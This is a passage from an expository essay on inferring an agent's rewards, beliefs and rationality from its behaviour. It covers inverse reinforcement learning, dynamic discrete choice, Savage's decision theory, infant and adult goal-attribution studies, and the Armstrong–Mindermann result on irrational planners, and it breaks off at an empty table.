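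Economists studied this problem before inverse reinforcement learning existed. In their version of the inference, called dynamic discrete choice, they often assume that the reward of one act in each state is known. Rawat and Rust call this act an anchor. If the discount factor and the environment are also known, the choice frequencies determine all the other rewards.

The inferred reward depends heavily on the anchors, and Rawat and Rust warn that assuming them is "far from innocuous". One analyst assumes that the short road has a reward of 0, the office 10 and the café 4. She calculates that the short road is worth 9 and learns from the frequencies that the long road is worth 5.4 less. The long road is therefore worth 3.6, all of which comes from the café, so she concludes that the road has no reward of its own. Another analyst assumes a reward of 0 for the short road and both destinations,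 and concludes that the long road has a reward of −5.4. Each analyst gets a unique answer that fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but they disagree completely about what Ana will do after the swap.

Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in paid instalments. The researchers anchored the reward with the natural-sounding assumption that stopping at any episode is worth nothing and leads to nothing further. They used the resulting reward to evaluate pricing schemes, and found that charging for the most engaging episodes while leaving weaker ones free keeps people reading and raises revenue. The anchor requires stopping to be worth the same at every point in the story, which may not be true when a reader stops just before the murderer is revealed.

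Another approach restricts what a reward can depend on. If Ana's reward depends only on where she is, the road reward is ruled out, because it rewards two acts in the same place differently. The observed gap then implies that the office is worth 6 more than the café, so we can predict that she will follow the office to the long road. Fu and colleagues used this restriction in adversarial IRL, a method that learns a reward and a potential separately. They proved that, at its optimum, the method recovers the reward up to a constant when each act has only one possible outcome and the true reward depends only on the state.

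Their demonstration used a simulated four-legged ant, with two of its legs disabled after training. A controller trained by a rival method, whose implied reward depends on how the body moved during training, failed completely. With the reward learned by adversarial IRL, the ant developed a new crawling gait. The restriction suits an ant whose task is to move forward, but if Ana really does dislike the steep road, it produces a confident wrong prediction. Rawat and Rust observe that economic applications rarely meet the conditions of the proof, because people in those settings usually care partly about the act itself, such as paying for something.

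Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that observing behaviour under the same reward and two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can also resolve the ambiguity.

### Predictions that survive

An observer who can't identify the reward may still be able to answer the question he cares about. Suppose the council puts a toll on the short road that lowers Ana's reward for taking it by 6. Under the destination reward, the short road falls from 9 to 3 and the long road stays at 3.6. Under the road reward, the short road falls from 0 to −6 and the long road stays at −5.4. In both cases the long road is now better by 0.6. With $\beta = 1$, she pays the toll on 35% of mornings, and the neighbour can predict this without knowing which reward she has.

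If two rewards differ only by shaping, adding the same known amount to both leaves them differing by the same shaping. They therefore still produce the same behaviour as each other, as long as acts have the same effects as before and the discount factor is unchanged. The table applies this reasoning to some other changes.

| Change | Destination reward | Road reward |
|---|---|---|
| A toll of 6 on the short road | Long road better by 0.6 | Long road better by 0.6 |
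| A free breakfast worth 7 at the café | Long road better by 0.9 | Long road better by 0.9 |
| Being at the café becomes three times as rewarding | Long road better by 1.8 | Short road better by 5.4 |
| Ana becomes less patient (discount factor 0.5) | Short road better by 3 | Short road better by 5.4 |
| The destinations swap | Long road better by 5.4 | Short road better by 5.4 |

The breakfast and the tripling both improve the café, but the neighbour knows only how much the breakfast adds. Tripling the café's reward raises it to 12 under the destination reward but leaves it at 0 under the road reward.

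An observer can also safely predict what an agent will do after an option is removed, if the observer knows how often the agent chose each of the others. Suppose the short road closes and Ana has to choose between the long road and the canal. Under the Boltzmann rule, her rare past trips along each show which she prefers and by how much. If she always takes the best option, she has made no such trips, and Ng and Russell's inequalities compare the short road with each alternative but not the alternatives with each other. After seeing 250 left turns in a year, the neighbour likewise has little basis for ranking the alternatives, whichever rule Ana follows.

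The neighbour can also draw some conclusions about Ana's welfare. Forcing her off the short road makes her 5.4 worse off under either reward, because shaping shifts the value of every act at home by the same amount. But he can't tell how good her mornings are, since the best act is worth 9 under one reward and 0 under the other. Nor can he tell whether she is better off at the office or at the café.

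These distinctions matter more in economics than in most of machine learning. Rawat and Rust explain that economists estimate preferences mainly to predict choices under untried policies, while IRL researchers mainly want to train machines from demonstrations. A machine that works where the demonstrator worked can use any of the shaped rewards, because they all produce the same behaviour there. They cite a Google Maps project that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24% on its own measure. To recommend routes on the same roads, Google doesn't need to know whether drivers dislike a road or the place it leads to.

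Tests on held-out data don't expose the ambiguity either. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues learned a reward from taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh and predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had set aside. That was a real test of prediction, but the drivers were using the same streets, so every shaped version of the learned reward would have done equally well.

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that models of people's underlying preferences predict the effects of policy changes better than summaries of past choices do. His argument assumes that the preferences stay the same when the policy changes, and the analyst still has to recover them. The study of Danish car taxes looks like a fairly favourable case, because a tax on new cars, like the toll on the short road, adds a known cost to one act. But if the tax also changed how second-hand prices develop, buying a car would have different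 consequences than before, and part of the prediction would depend on assumptions that can't be checked against the old data.

Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues showing that important classes of counterfactual predictions are robust even when the reward is only partially identified. This suggests that an observer could compute the prediction under every reward he can't exclude and, if the results agree, ignore the ambiguity for that question.

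### Choosing when the predictions conflict

Sometimes the reward functions that fit imply different actions, and somebody has to act anyway. Suppose a machine must walk to work on Ana's behalf after the swap, having seen only what she did before it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) study this kind of problem in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, where a learner must extend an expert's behaviour to a new environment, possibly with a limit on costs. They sort existing methods into three groups by how each method handles the reward functions that fit.

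- Best-case methods pick any reward that fits and act on it. If they pick the road reward and Ana has the destination reward, the machine takes the short road to the café and loses 5.4.
- Worst-case methods choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. With only these two rewards to consider, the machine should toss a coin between the roads, which costs it 2.7 on average whichever reward is the true one.
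- On-average methods give each reward a weight and minimise the average loss.

Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging because they consider the first approach too optimistic and the second often too cautious. To average, the machine only needs to compute the average reward function, or centroid, and plan with that. For a fixed policy in a fixed environment, total value is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy's average value over many reward functions equals its value under the centroid.

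For Ana, let the destination reward have weight $q$ and the road reward $1-q$. After the swap, the short road is worth $3.6q$ under the average reward, and the long road is worth $9q - 5.4(1-q)$. The long road is better exactly when $q$ is above one half, and the two roads tie at 1.8 when the weights are equal.

There is no obvious way to choose among the compatible rewards. The potential $h$ can be arbitrarily large, so the set of compatible rewards is unbounded, and weighting them all equally doesn't define an average. A common solution is to treat every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this apparently neutral choice favours some policies over others before any behaviour is observed.

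A small example of our own shows how this can happen. An agent can stop at home and collect one reward, or walk to a square, collect a different reward, and then choose between two more. If all four rewards are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and there is no discounting, an optimal agent walks to the square about 64% of the time. It favours the square because it can then take the better of two further rewards. An observer who assumes rewards are distributed this way therefore expects agents to keep their options open before seeing any behaviour.

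Lazzati and Metelli replace this starting point with one that doesn't favour any policy. For agents that always act optimally, every deterministic policy starts out equally likely. They derive a formula for the centroid of the compatible rewards and give an algorithm that estimates it from demonstrations alone. Their method gives a machine a principled way to act when it has no other information. I don't think it reveals much about what Ana wants, because neutrality between policies depends on how the modeller describes the acts. If he counts taking the long road as two acts, one for each pavement, twice as many policies start along that road, and the neutral starting point assigns a higher probability to her taking it.

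### When the observer doesn't know where untried acts lead

So far the neighbour has known the map and Ana's whole policy. In practice he may have only a fixed set of records and no chance to explore or ask her anything. This is the setting of offline IRL, which Lazzati and colleagues analyse for an expert who always takes the same action in a given situation.

Lazzati and colleagues first address the expert's unknown behaviour outside the support, which is the set of states the expert reaches. An earlier definition accepted a reward only if it made the expert's policy optimal in every state, which nobody can check outside the support. Their definition requires only that the policy earn the highest possible total reward from the actual starting point. They prove that the policy does so exactly when the expert's act at each state in the support is at least as good as every other act, however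 the expert would behave after leaving the support.

Suppose the neighbour knows that the long road leads to the café but not what Ana would order there. He considers a reward under which the office is worth 10, coffee 4 and cake 12. If she went to the café and ordered cake, the long road would be worth 10.8, which is more than 9, so he can reject this reward. If cake is worth only 8, the long road is worth at most 7.2, so he can't reject the reward. In both cases, he makes up for not knowing what she would order by considering everything she could order.

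The transition probabilities are harder to do without, and Ana's record doesn't show where the long road leads. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in such cases the exact set of compatible rewards is impossible to learn, even from unlimited data of the same kind. They propose two sets that the observer can learn instead, an inner set of rewards that fit under *every* environment consistent with the data and an outer set of rewards that fit under *at least one*. The exact set lies between them, and no learnable sets enclose it more tightly.

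Suppose the neighbour knows only that the long road ends at either the office or the café, and forget about the menu.

| Candidate reward | Long road leads to the café | Long road leads to the office | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination reward (office 10, café 4) | 3.6 against 9: fits | 9 against 9: fits | Inner set |
| Road reward (long road −5.4) | −5.4 against 0: fits | −5.4 against 0: fits | Inner set |
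| Office 10, café 12 | 10.8 against 9: doesn't fit | 9 against 9: fits | Outer set only |
| Office 10, café 4, long road 20 | 23.6 against 9: doesn't fit | 29 against 9: doesn't fit | Neither |

The inner set is never empty, because the observer can always give a reward of 0 to whatever the expert did and −1 to everything else, and this reward fits no matter where the untried acts lead. A machine trained on a reward from the inner set can do as well as the expert, but only while the environment stays the same. For example, the destination reward and the road reward are both in the inner set, but they lead to opposite choices after the swap.

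Records of someone else's behaviour can narrow the gap between the inner and outer sets. Lazzati and colleagues allow for a second dataset from a person or machine that also tries acts the expert avoids. If this dataset covers every act in every state, the inner and outer sets both match the true one. They show that the observer needs enough records of the expert to have probably seen every state the expert visits, and that this number doesn't depend on the accuracy wanted. The number of records needed in the second dataset grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many.

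With limited data, either estimated set can include rewards that don't fit and omit rewards that do. The second algorithm, PIRLO, is cautious enough that, with high probability, every reward in its inner set really fits and its outer set includes every reward that does.

### Treatments that patients did not receive

Doctors can rarely try a treatment they would otherwise avoid just to see what happens. In *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020) infer doctors' priorities from existing patient records, an approach they call batch IRL. They estimate the outcomes of untried treatments from other patients' records, whereas the inner and outer sets leave untried acts open.

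In their main illustration, a doctor decides whether to treat a tumour. The reward for a decision $a$, given the patient's history $h$ (here a medical record, not a potential), is a weighted sum of two expected outcomes:

$$R(h,a) = w_u\, E[U(a) \mid h] + w_z\, E[Z(a) \mid h]$$

$U(a)$ is the tumour volume that would follow decision $a$, and $Z(a)$ is the severity of the side effects. Both weights are negative for a doctor who wants less of each. If $w_u$ is the larger in magnitude, the doctor treats aggressively, because shrinking the tumour matters more to them than avoiding side effects. The formula also excludes rival reward functions like the road reward, because it has no term for disliking a drug regardless of its effects.

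Their method first estimates the outcome of each treatment for each history, including treatments the patient didn't receive. It then searches for the weights, starting from a random policy. It predicts the outcomes that policy would produce, picks weights that favour the doctors' outcomes over the predicted ones, and finds the best policy for those weights. It repeats these steps with the new policy until the policy's outcomes are close to the doctors'. Every stage uses estimated outcomes for treatments patients didn't receive, because the candidate policies would often have chosen different treatments than the doctors did.

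Errors in these estimates turn into errors about what the doctor values. Suppose that, on some scale, treatment would leave patients with a given history with an average tumour volume of 2 and side effects of 5. Without treatment, the figures would be 6 and 1. Ignoring later visits, a doctor who treats them must satisfy

$$2w_u + 5w_z \;\ge\; 6w_u + w_z$$

which means that $w_u$ is at least as large in size as $w_z$. But suppose that doctors withhold treatment mainly from patients who look well, and that the records don't mention how patients look. The untreated patients might then have an average tumour volume of only 3. An analyst who puts 3 in place of 6 will conclude that the doctor gives tumours at least four times the weight of side effects. The doctor would seem reckless only because the analyst has underestimated what happens to patients without treatment.

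To avoid this, Bica and colleagues assume that the records include everything that affects both the treatment and its outcome. Even with complete records, earlier treatments complicate the comparison because they change the patient's condition, which influences later treatments. The usual corrections are to give more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unlikely for them, or to describe patients' histories in a way that makes the treatment groups comparable.

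The method also assumes that every treatment has some chance of being given at every step. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the agent always takes the best action. The method works because doctors' choices vary. If all doctors agreed on the best treatment for a given history and always chose it, no patient with that history would receive the alternative, and the data would not show its effect.

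Bica and colleagues describe doctors as behaving *as if* they weighed these expected outcomes, but do not claim that doctors calculate them. The weights can therefore mislead even when every estimate is correct. If a doctor prescribes a drug freely because she wrongly believes it has few side effects, an analyst who uses the true figures will conclude that the doctor cares little about side effects.

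## Telling beliefs apart from values

To allow for the doctor's false belief about side effects, an analyst would first have to find out what she believes, and her prescriptions may be his only evidence. He then has two unknowns, her beliefs and her values, and he can learn from each prescription only something about how they combine.

### A call at poker

Xavier O'Rourke devised a poker example in which this happens in a single move. Alice has four tens, counting the shared cards, and everyone except Bob has folded. She can lose only if Bob holds the two cards that would give him a straight flush. Bob has raised, and Alice doesn't have enough money to raise again, so she can either call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and let him take the pot.

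Alice may think it very unlikely that Bob has those two cards, or she may take his confident betting as a sign that he does. She probably wants the money. But she might prefer to take Bob home, and think he'll be more receptive later in the evening if he wins. In that case, she is trying to lose as much as she can.

| | Thinks Bob has the worse hand | Thinks Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
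| Wants the money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob to win it | Folds | Calls |

If Alice calls, an observer can rule out two of the four combinations, but both beliefs and both aims are still possible. To use our own numbers, suppose that by calling she stands to win $300 or lose $100, and that she thinks Bob has a straight flush with probability $p$. Calling then gains her $300 - 400p$ dollars on average, compared with folding. So if she calls, either she wants to win money and her $p$ is below three quarters, or she wants to lose money and her $p$ is above three quarters.

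Watching other hands may not help, because Alice could have played to win all evening thinking that Bob would enjoy a final victory more against a strong opponent. The observer could ask her, but people have good reasons to lie about both poker and attraction. If Alice could also raise, the observer would have more behaviour to interpret, but he would also need to consider more theories about how she expects Bob to respond.

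It would help to know what Alice would do if Bob's cards were face up. We would then know what she believed about his hand, so if she called when it was worse than hers, that would show she wanted the money. This is a counterfactual about her behaviour, because in a real game Bob's cards are face down.

### Getting both from preferences

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how an observer could, in principle, work out both an agent's beliefs and her values from enough of her preferences. His theory distinguishes states of the world, which the agent can't control and may be unsure about, from the outcomes she cares about. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella assigns a pleasant walk to dry weather and a miserable one to rain.

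The observer first measures Ana's beliefs. He offers her a choice between a coffee if it rains and a coffee if a fair coin lands heads. If she prefers to bet on rain, she apparently thinks rain is more likely than heads. By comparing rain with the results of several tosses, he can narrow down her probability for rain as far as he likes. He can then measure her values. Suppose Ana prefers coffee to tea and tea to nothing, and is indifferent between getting tea for sure and a bet that she thinks has a three-quarters chance of winning her coffee and otherwise gives her nothing. If getting nothing has a value of 0 and coffee has a value of 1, tea has a value of 0.75.

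This works if Ana's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms. She must be able to rank all acts consistently. When two acts have the same outcome in some state, that state must not affect her choice between them. Her ranking of outcomes must not depend on the state, and the size of a prize must not affect which event she would rather bet on. She must also prefer some outcome to another, and there must be events of arbitrarily small probability. Savage proved that exactly one assignment of probabilities then fits her preferences, together with a utility scale that, like a temperature scale, is fixed except for its zero point and unit.

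Real choices reveal far fewer preferences than this. In Savage's own example, a man making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and the sixth may be rotten.

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
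| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Suppose he breaks it into the bowl. Let $p$ be his probability that the egg is rotten, $w$ the nuisance of washing a saucer, and $V$ how much better a five-egg omelette is than none. Using the saucer costs him $w$ for certain and saves him $V$ with probability $p$, so choosing the bowl over the saucer shows only that

$$p \le \frac{w}{V}$$

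If he minds washing up a twentieth as much as losing his omelette, he must think the chance of a rotten egg is at most 5%. If he minds washing up half as much as losing the omelette, he might think the chance is as high as 50%. Gaifman and Liu (2018) point out in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* that a few such choices constrain the probabilities and utilities but usually don't determine them.

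### Preferences between acts nobody could perform

To get a unique answer, Savage needs the man to have preferences about every assignment of outcomes to states. The table contains six different outcomes and two states, so there are 36 assignments, and the man can perform three of them. The other 33 include "constant acts", which give the same outcome in every state. One gives him a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten.

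Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, call this a miracle. The man may be able to imagine it, but he would also have to rank it alongside his real options. They make the same complaint about another of Savage's examples, in which a woman going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racquet, but not both. One outcome is a refreshing swim with her friends, and another is sitting on a beach with a new racquet while they swim. A constant act would have to give her the swim even if the picnic is nowhere near water.

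Describing the outcomes more simply, as owning a racquet or owning a bathing suit, would make them possible anywhere, but which she would rather own depends on where the picnic is. Savage needs her ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes this as a tension within the theory. The outcomes have to include everything that affects their value, such as the weather in which someone drinks lemonade. But once "lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, the theory requires an act that produces it even when the weather is cold.

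John Broome coined the term "rectangular field assumption" for the requirement that every assignment be available. His work also raises a more general question about preferences that nobody could act on. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he considers the view that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. His example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

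Maurice's preferences seem circular, but he can reply that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. This removes the circle, and consistency requires only that he prefer the first outcome to the second. He can never choose between the two, because each includes the alternative he turned down, so no record of his choices could show whether he has this preference. Broome argues that if rationality places no further limits on preferences, the rule against circular preferences excludes nothing, since anyone can escape it by redescribing the outcomes.

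So an observer can't test Maurice's consistency until he has decided which outcomes count as different. One could reasonably defend the axioms of decision theory by saying that they apply only after someone has listed what matters to the agent, but an observer who doesn't know what matters to Maurice still has to make that list.

One of several replies to the specific complaint about Savage is to replace each outcome with a sum of money, which the man could receive whether or not the egg was rotten. Gaifman and Liu object that it isn't clear what it means for money to be equivalent to the omelette he is in the middle of making. They add that Savage's theory was attractive because it could evaluate outcomes other than winning or losing money or goods.

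Gaifman and Liu's solution uses only two constant acts, one better than the other. An observer uses bets between these two to find the agent's probabilities. He then takes an act she could really perform and looks for a bet she considers equally good. He can work out the utility of an outcome from acts in which it really occurs, so the agent doesn't have to consider getting a six-egg omelette in the state where the egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu show that this is enough for any decision with finitely many options and outcomes. Their method avoids most of the impossible acts, but the agent still needs preferences about a very large number of bets.

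Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, requires only preferences about things the agent considers possible. But its results are less definite, because two probability assignments may fit Ana's preferences and differ on which of two events is more likely, even if her preferences satisfy all of the theory's conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored the theory. James Joyce thinks the theory gets this right, because we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on preferences to determine beliefs completely. He suggests restoring uniqueness by adding assumptions about Ana's beliefs themselves. Richard Bradley showed in 1998 that adding preferences about conditionals also restores it.

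### The same choices with different beliefs

Even an observer who knew every preference that Savage asks for could not separate beliefs from values without a further assumption. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Two explanations fit her preferences equally well. In the first, she thinks rain has a probability of 1/2. In the second, she thinks it has a probability of 1/3, but everything that happens in the rain matters twice as much to her.

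| | Value if dry | Value in rain | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation: no umbrella | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| First explanation: umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second explanation: no umbrella | 10 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Second explanation: umbrella | 4 | 8 | 5.33 |

She leaves the umbrella at home on both explanations. This isn't a coincidence of the numbers chosen. If an act is worth $u_d$ in dry weather and $u_r$ in rain on the first explanation, its expected value on the second is

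$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,u_d + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(2u_r) = \tfrac{4}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,u_d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_r\right)$$

which is always four thirds of its expected value on the first. The two explanations therefore agree about every choice Ana could face, including choices between constant acts. The same method works for any probability between 0 and 1. She could even think that rain has a 1% chance, provided that everything in the rain matters 99 times as much.

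Savage's method of measuring beliefs doesn't get around this. On the first explanation, a bet that wins a coffee if it rains and a bet that wins a coffee if a coin lands heads are each worth half a coffee, so Ana is indifferent between them. On the second, a coffee is worth 2 in the rain and 1 otherwise, so the bet on rain is worth $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = \tfrac{2}{3}$. The coin is as likely to land heads in either weather, so the bet on heads is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}$. Ana is again indifferent, but here an observer who concluded that she thought rain as likely as heads would be wrong.

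Watching how she reacts to evidence doesn't help either. Suppose she sees dark clouds, which she thinks are twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. Her probability for rain rises from 1/2 to 2/3 on the first explanation and from 1/3 to 1/2 on the second. She now takes the umbrella under either explanation.

Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on the state in this way. Savage's axioms can't exclude it here, because they restrict only Ana's preferences, which are the same under both explanations. Savage gets a unique answer by also requiring that each outcome have the same utility in every state. Gaifman and Liu's version needs this requirement for its two constant acts, so it reduces the number of impossible acts but doesn't remove the ambiguity.

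Savage found a case in which two seemingly equivalent sets of preferences led to different pairs of probability and utility. He blamed the way he had simplified the decision, which he called constructing a "small world". *State-Dependent Utilities* traces the difference to which acts each description treats as constant, and proves that one can find a unique state-dependent utility without assuming that any prize has the same value in every state. The method requires a new kind of hypothetical act, in which a separate experiment determines both the prize and the state.

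In Ana's case, we could ask what she would do if a fair coin decided the weather. On the first explanation, she still leaves the umbrella at home. On the second, going without it is worth 5 and taking it is worth $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 = 6$, so she takes it. The question separates the two explanations because the coin fixes her belief, just as turning over Bob's cards would have fixed Alice's. Since a coin can't decide the weather, the nearest practical test is to give Ana a forecast of a 50% chance of rain and see whether she changes her mind. This works only if she adopts the forecast as her own probability. To know whether she has, the observer needs evidence about her beliefs besides her choices, such as what she says.

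Even if there were a unique answer, some philosophers doubt that it would describe what Ana actually believes and wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cites the objection that an agent's preferences could satisfy Savage's axioms while being quite disconnected from her real beliefs and desires. It replies that the best explanation of such orderly preferences is still that she has the beliefs and desires inferred from them and acts on them. That seems right when the alternative is a coincidence, but it doesn't help us choose between the two explanations of Ana's umbrella, since both are orderly.

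### What infants expect

People attribute aims to each other despite this ambiguity, and they start young. In 1995 György Gergely, Zoltán Nádasdy, Gergely Csibra and Szilvia Bíró reported an experiment in which one-year-olds watched an animation of a small circle that reached a large one by jumping over a barrier. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier and showed two new films. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

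Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. If they had learned only how the circle moved, the straight path should have surprised them, because it was new, but they looked longer at the familiar jump. A second group had first seen the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way, so the jump had never served a purpose. These infants didn't show the same preference in the test films, which suggests that the first group wasn't just more interested in jumping.

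The infants in the first group seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest available route to its goal, though they had never seen it in that situation. This expectation was a conditional about behaviour, and it came from an assumption about the circle's goal. But looking time is an indirect measure, and the experiment didn't require the infants to think about beliefs. Their expectation makes sense if they assumed that the circle would respond to the barrier's absence, because a circle that still believed the barrier was there would have jumped.

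*From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (Uchiyama, 2026) also distinguishes attributing goals, which infants do in their first year, from reasoning about someone who acts on a false belief, which develops later. The second task is harder because the observer must work out what the act would have achieved if the world were as the agent thinks it is.

### The student and the food trucks

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe, Joshua Tenenbaum and their co-authors studied how adults infer beliefs and desires together. In their experiments, people watched animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks, which could be Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. In a typical case, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes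 back to eat Korean food.

Most viewers conclude that he wanted Mexican food, although no Mexican truck was in sight. He must have preferred something to Korean food, or he wouldn't have walked on. It wasn't Lebanese food, since he turned back when he found it. They also conclude that he thought the Mexican truck might be in the far spot. He never bought Mexican food, so this inference depends on what he would have done if the truck had been there.

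The detour still leaves a trade-off between belief and value. Suppose that Korean food is worth 6 to the student, Mexican food is worth $m$, and walking on to look costs him 1. If he thinks there is a probability $p$ that the Mexican truck is in the far spot, looking is worthwhile when

$$p\,(m - 6) > 1$$

If Mexican food is worth 8 to him, he must have thought the truck more likely than not to be there. If it is worth 16, a probability just above 10% would have been enough. The order of his preferences is much clearer than their strength or his degree of confidence.

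After each animation, people rated how much the student liked each kind of food and what he had expected to find in the far spot. The researchers compared these ratings with the results of a model that uses Bayes' rule to find the combinations of desire and belief that best explain the student's path. In the model, the student plans his route according to what he wants and believes, revises his beliefs when he sees a parking spot, and chooses acts by something like the Boltzmann rule. The model's results matched people's ratings of his desires closely and their ratings of his beliefs somewhat less closely. A simpler model in which the student always knows where the trucks are did much worse, because a student who knew would have had no reason to go and look.

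The comparison shows that people's inferences are somewhat like the model's. It doesn't show that either set of inferences is right, because the animated student has no real desires to check them against. The task also removes most of the difficulty that real observers face. Everyone knows the map, the three possible lunches and the effort of walking, and nobody has to consider whether the student is avoiding a friend by the Korean truck.

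Uchiyama argues that in this kind of inference, the observer considers only goals they already know. Someone who had never heard of a postal service could watch a person put a letter into a box, try one belief or desire after another, and still not understand the act. The observer doesn't know a conditional about outcomes, namely that if a letter is put into the box, it will reach another town. Uchiyama suggests that people who can't explain an act may start to look for something hidden in the environment instead of in the agent's mind. The paper reports no experiment that tests this proposal about human learning.

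### An experiment with simulated agents

With artificial agents, researchers can check an inference against the instructions they gave the agent. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) had a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in a text-based dungeon. They gave each character one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems". They trained other programs to identify both from the characters' behaviour, using 10,338 games with about 1.2 million recorded steps.

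The programs identified the characters' motivation 98–100% of the time. The best program at identifying belief systems was right 34% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. It did best with the most destructive characters, because betrayal and theft were distinctive, whereas helping a stranger could come from kindness, following rules or a wish for balance.

The belief systems in this experiment are mostly moral values. They come from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which sorts characters by whether they are good, neutral or evil and by whether they are lawful, neutral or chaotic. The experiment therefore compares simple goals with broad moral outlooks. It didn't test whether an observer can tell what an agent thinks is true, so it doesn't show that values are easier to infer than beliefs.

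The high score for motivations also depended on the set-up. The dungeon contained objects designed to reveal motivation, such as a heavy golden idol that a character seeking wealth should take and one in a hurry should leave. The programs were given the characters' questions as well as their actions, and asking what a sceptre is worth is a strong hint that a character wants wealth. Starace and Soule kept only games in which the characters' behaviour fit their assigned profiles closely enough. Even so, the labels are sometimes doubtful. One character assigned to be chaotic and evil reported a warden's cruelty to the authorities, and the scoring system rated this behaviour 0.9 out of 1 for fitting the character's profile.

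When three other language models played the characters, the same programs identified motivations only 59–64% of the time and belief systems 11–22% of the time. The researchers hadn't retrained the programs on the new models' behaviour, so these figures show how badly the learned signs of each profile carried over, not how well retrained programs would have done.

An experiment could separate beliefs from values by giving two characters the same goal and falsely telling one of them that the direct route to the exit was blocked. An observer who saw only that character's detour would have to decide whether the character had been misinformed or had a different goal.

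## Telling values apart from irrationality

An agent that takes a detour may be misinformed, have an unusual goal, or be bad at getting what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study an observer who has to allow for the last possibility. The "planner" in their paper is the process that turns an agent's reward function into its policy. It includes any biases, oversights and false beliefs the agent has.

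The set-up otherwise makes the observer's task as easy as possible. Ana's neighbour knows where every act leads and knows her whole policy, including what she would do if the short road closed or the turnings swapped. He already knows how she would behave in any situation in the modelled environment, so more watching can't teach him anything, yet he still can't tell what she wants.

### Any reward fits some planner

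Formally, a planner $p$ is a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with Ana's policy $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner that returns $\pi$ when given $R$. The proof is that one such planner returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. So whether Ana wants to reach work quickly, drink coffee or never arrive, there is a planner under which she behaves exactly as she does.

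Watching Ana in more environments doesn't help the neighbour if he doesn't know that she is rational, because the planner can return whatever she does in those environments as well. If he did know, he could remove most of the ambiguity about her reward by watching her in enough different environments.

Ignorance of the reward can be costly for a machine that has to act on Ana's behalf. Its regret is the difference between the value of the best policy for her true reward and the value of the policy it follows. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever policy $\pi_m$ the machine follows,

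$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi_m, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\, R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Under some candidate reward function, the machine's policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy would. This is because if $R$ is a candidate, so is $-R$. Under $R$, the machine loses the difference in value between the best policy and its own. Under $-R$, the worst policy becomes the best, so the machine loses the difference between its own policy and the worst. The two losses add up to the difference between the best and worst policies, so one of them must be at least half of it. For example, the machine that tossed a coin between Ana's two roads after the swap lost 2.7 on average, half of the 5.4 it could have lost by picking the wrong road.

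The AI researcher Paul Christiano had already described the same problem, without the theorem, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks for any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person only lets a machine imitate her. To do better, the machine needs a model of her mistakes, so that it can discard the behaviour they produce. But that model can't be chosen for its predictive accuracy, because the table already gives perfect predictions. Christiano grants that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city.

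### Three degenerate pairs

Absurd explanations are hard to exclude. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three that fit any policy. Suppose Ana turns left on ordinary mornings, and turns right if the short road closes or the turnings swap.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
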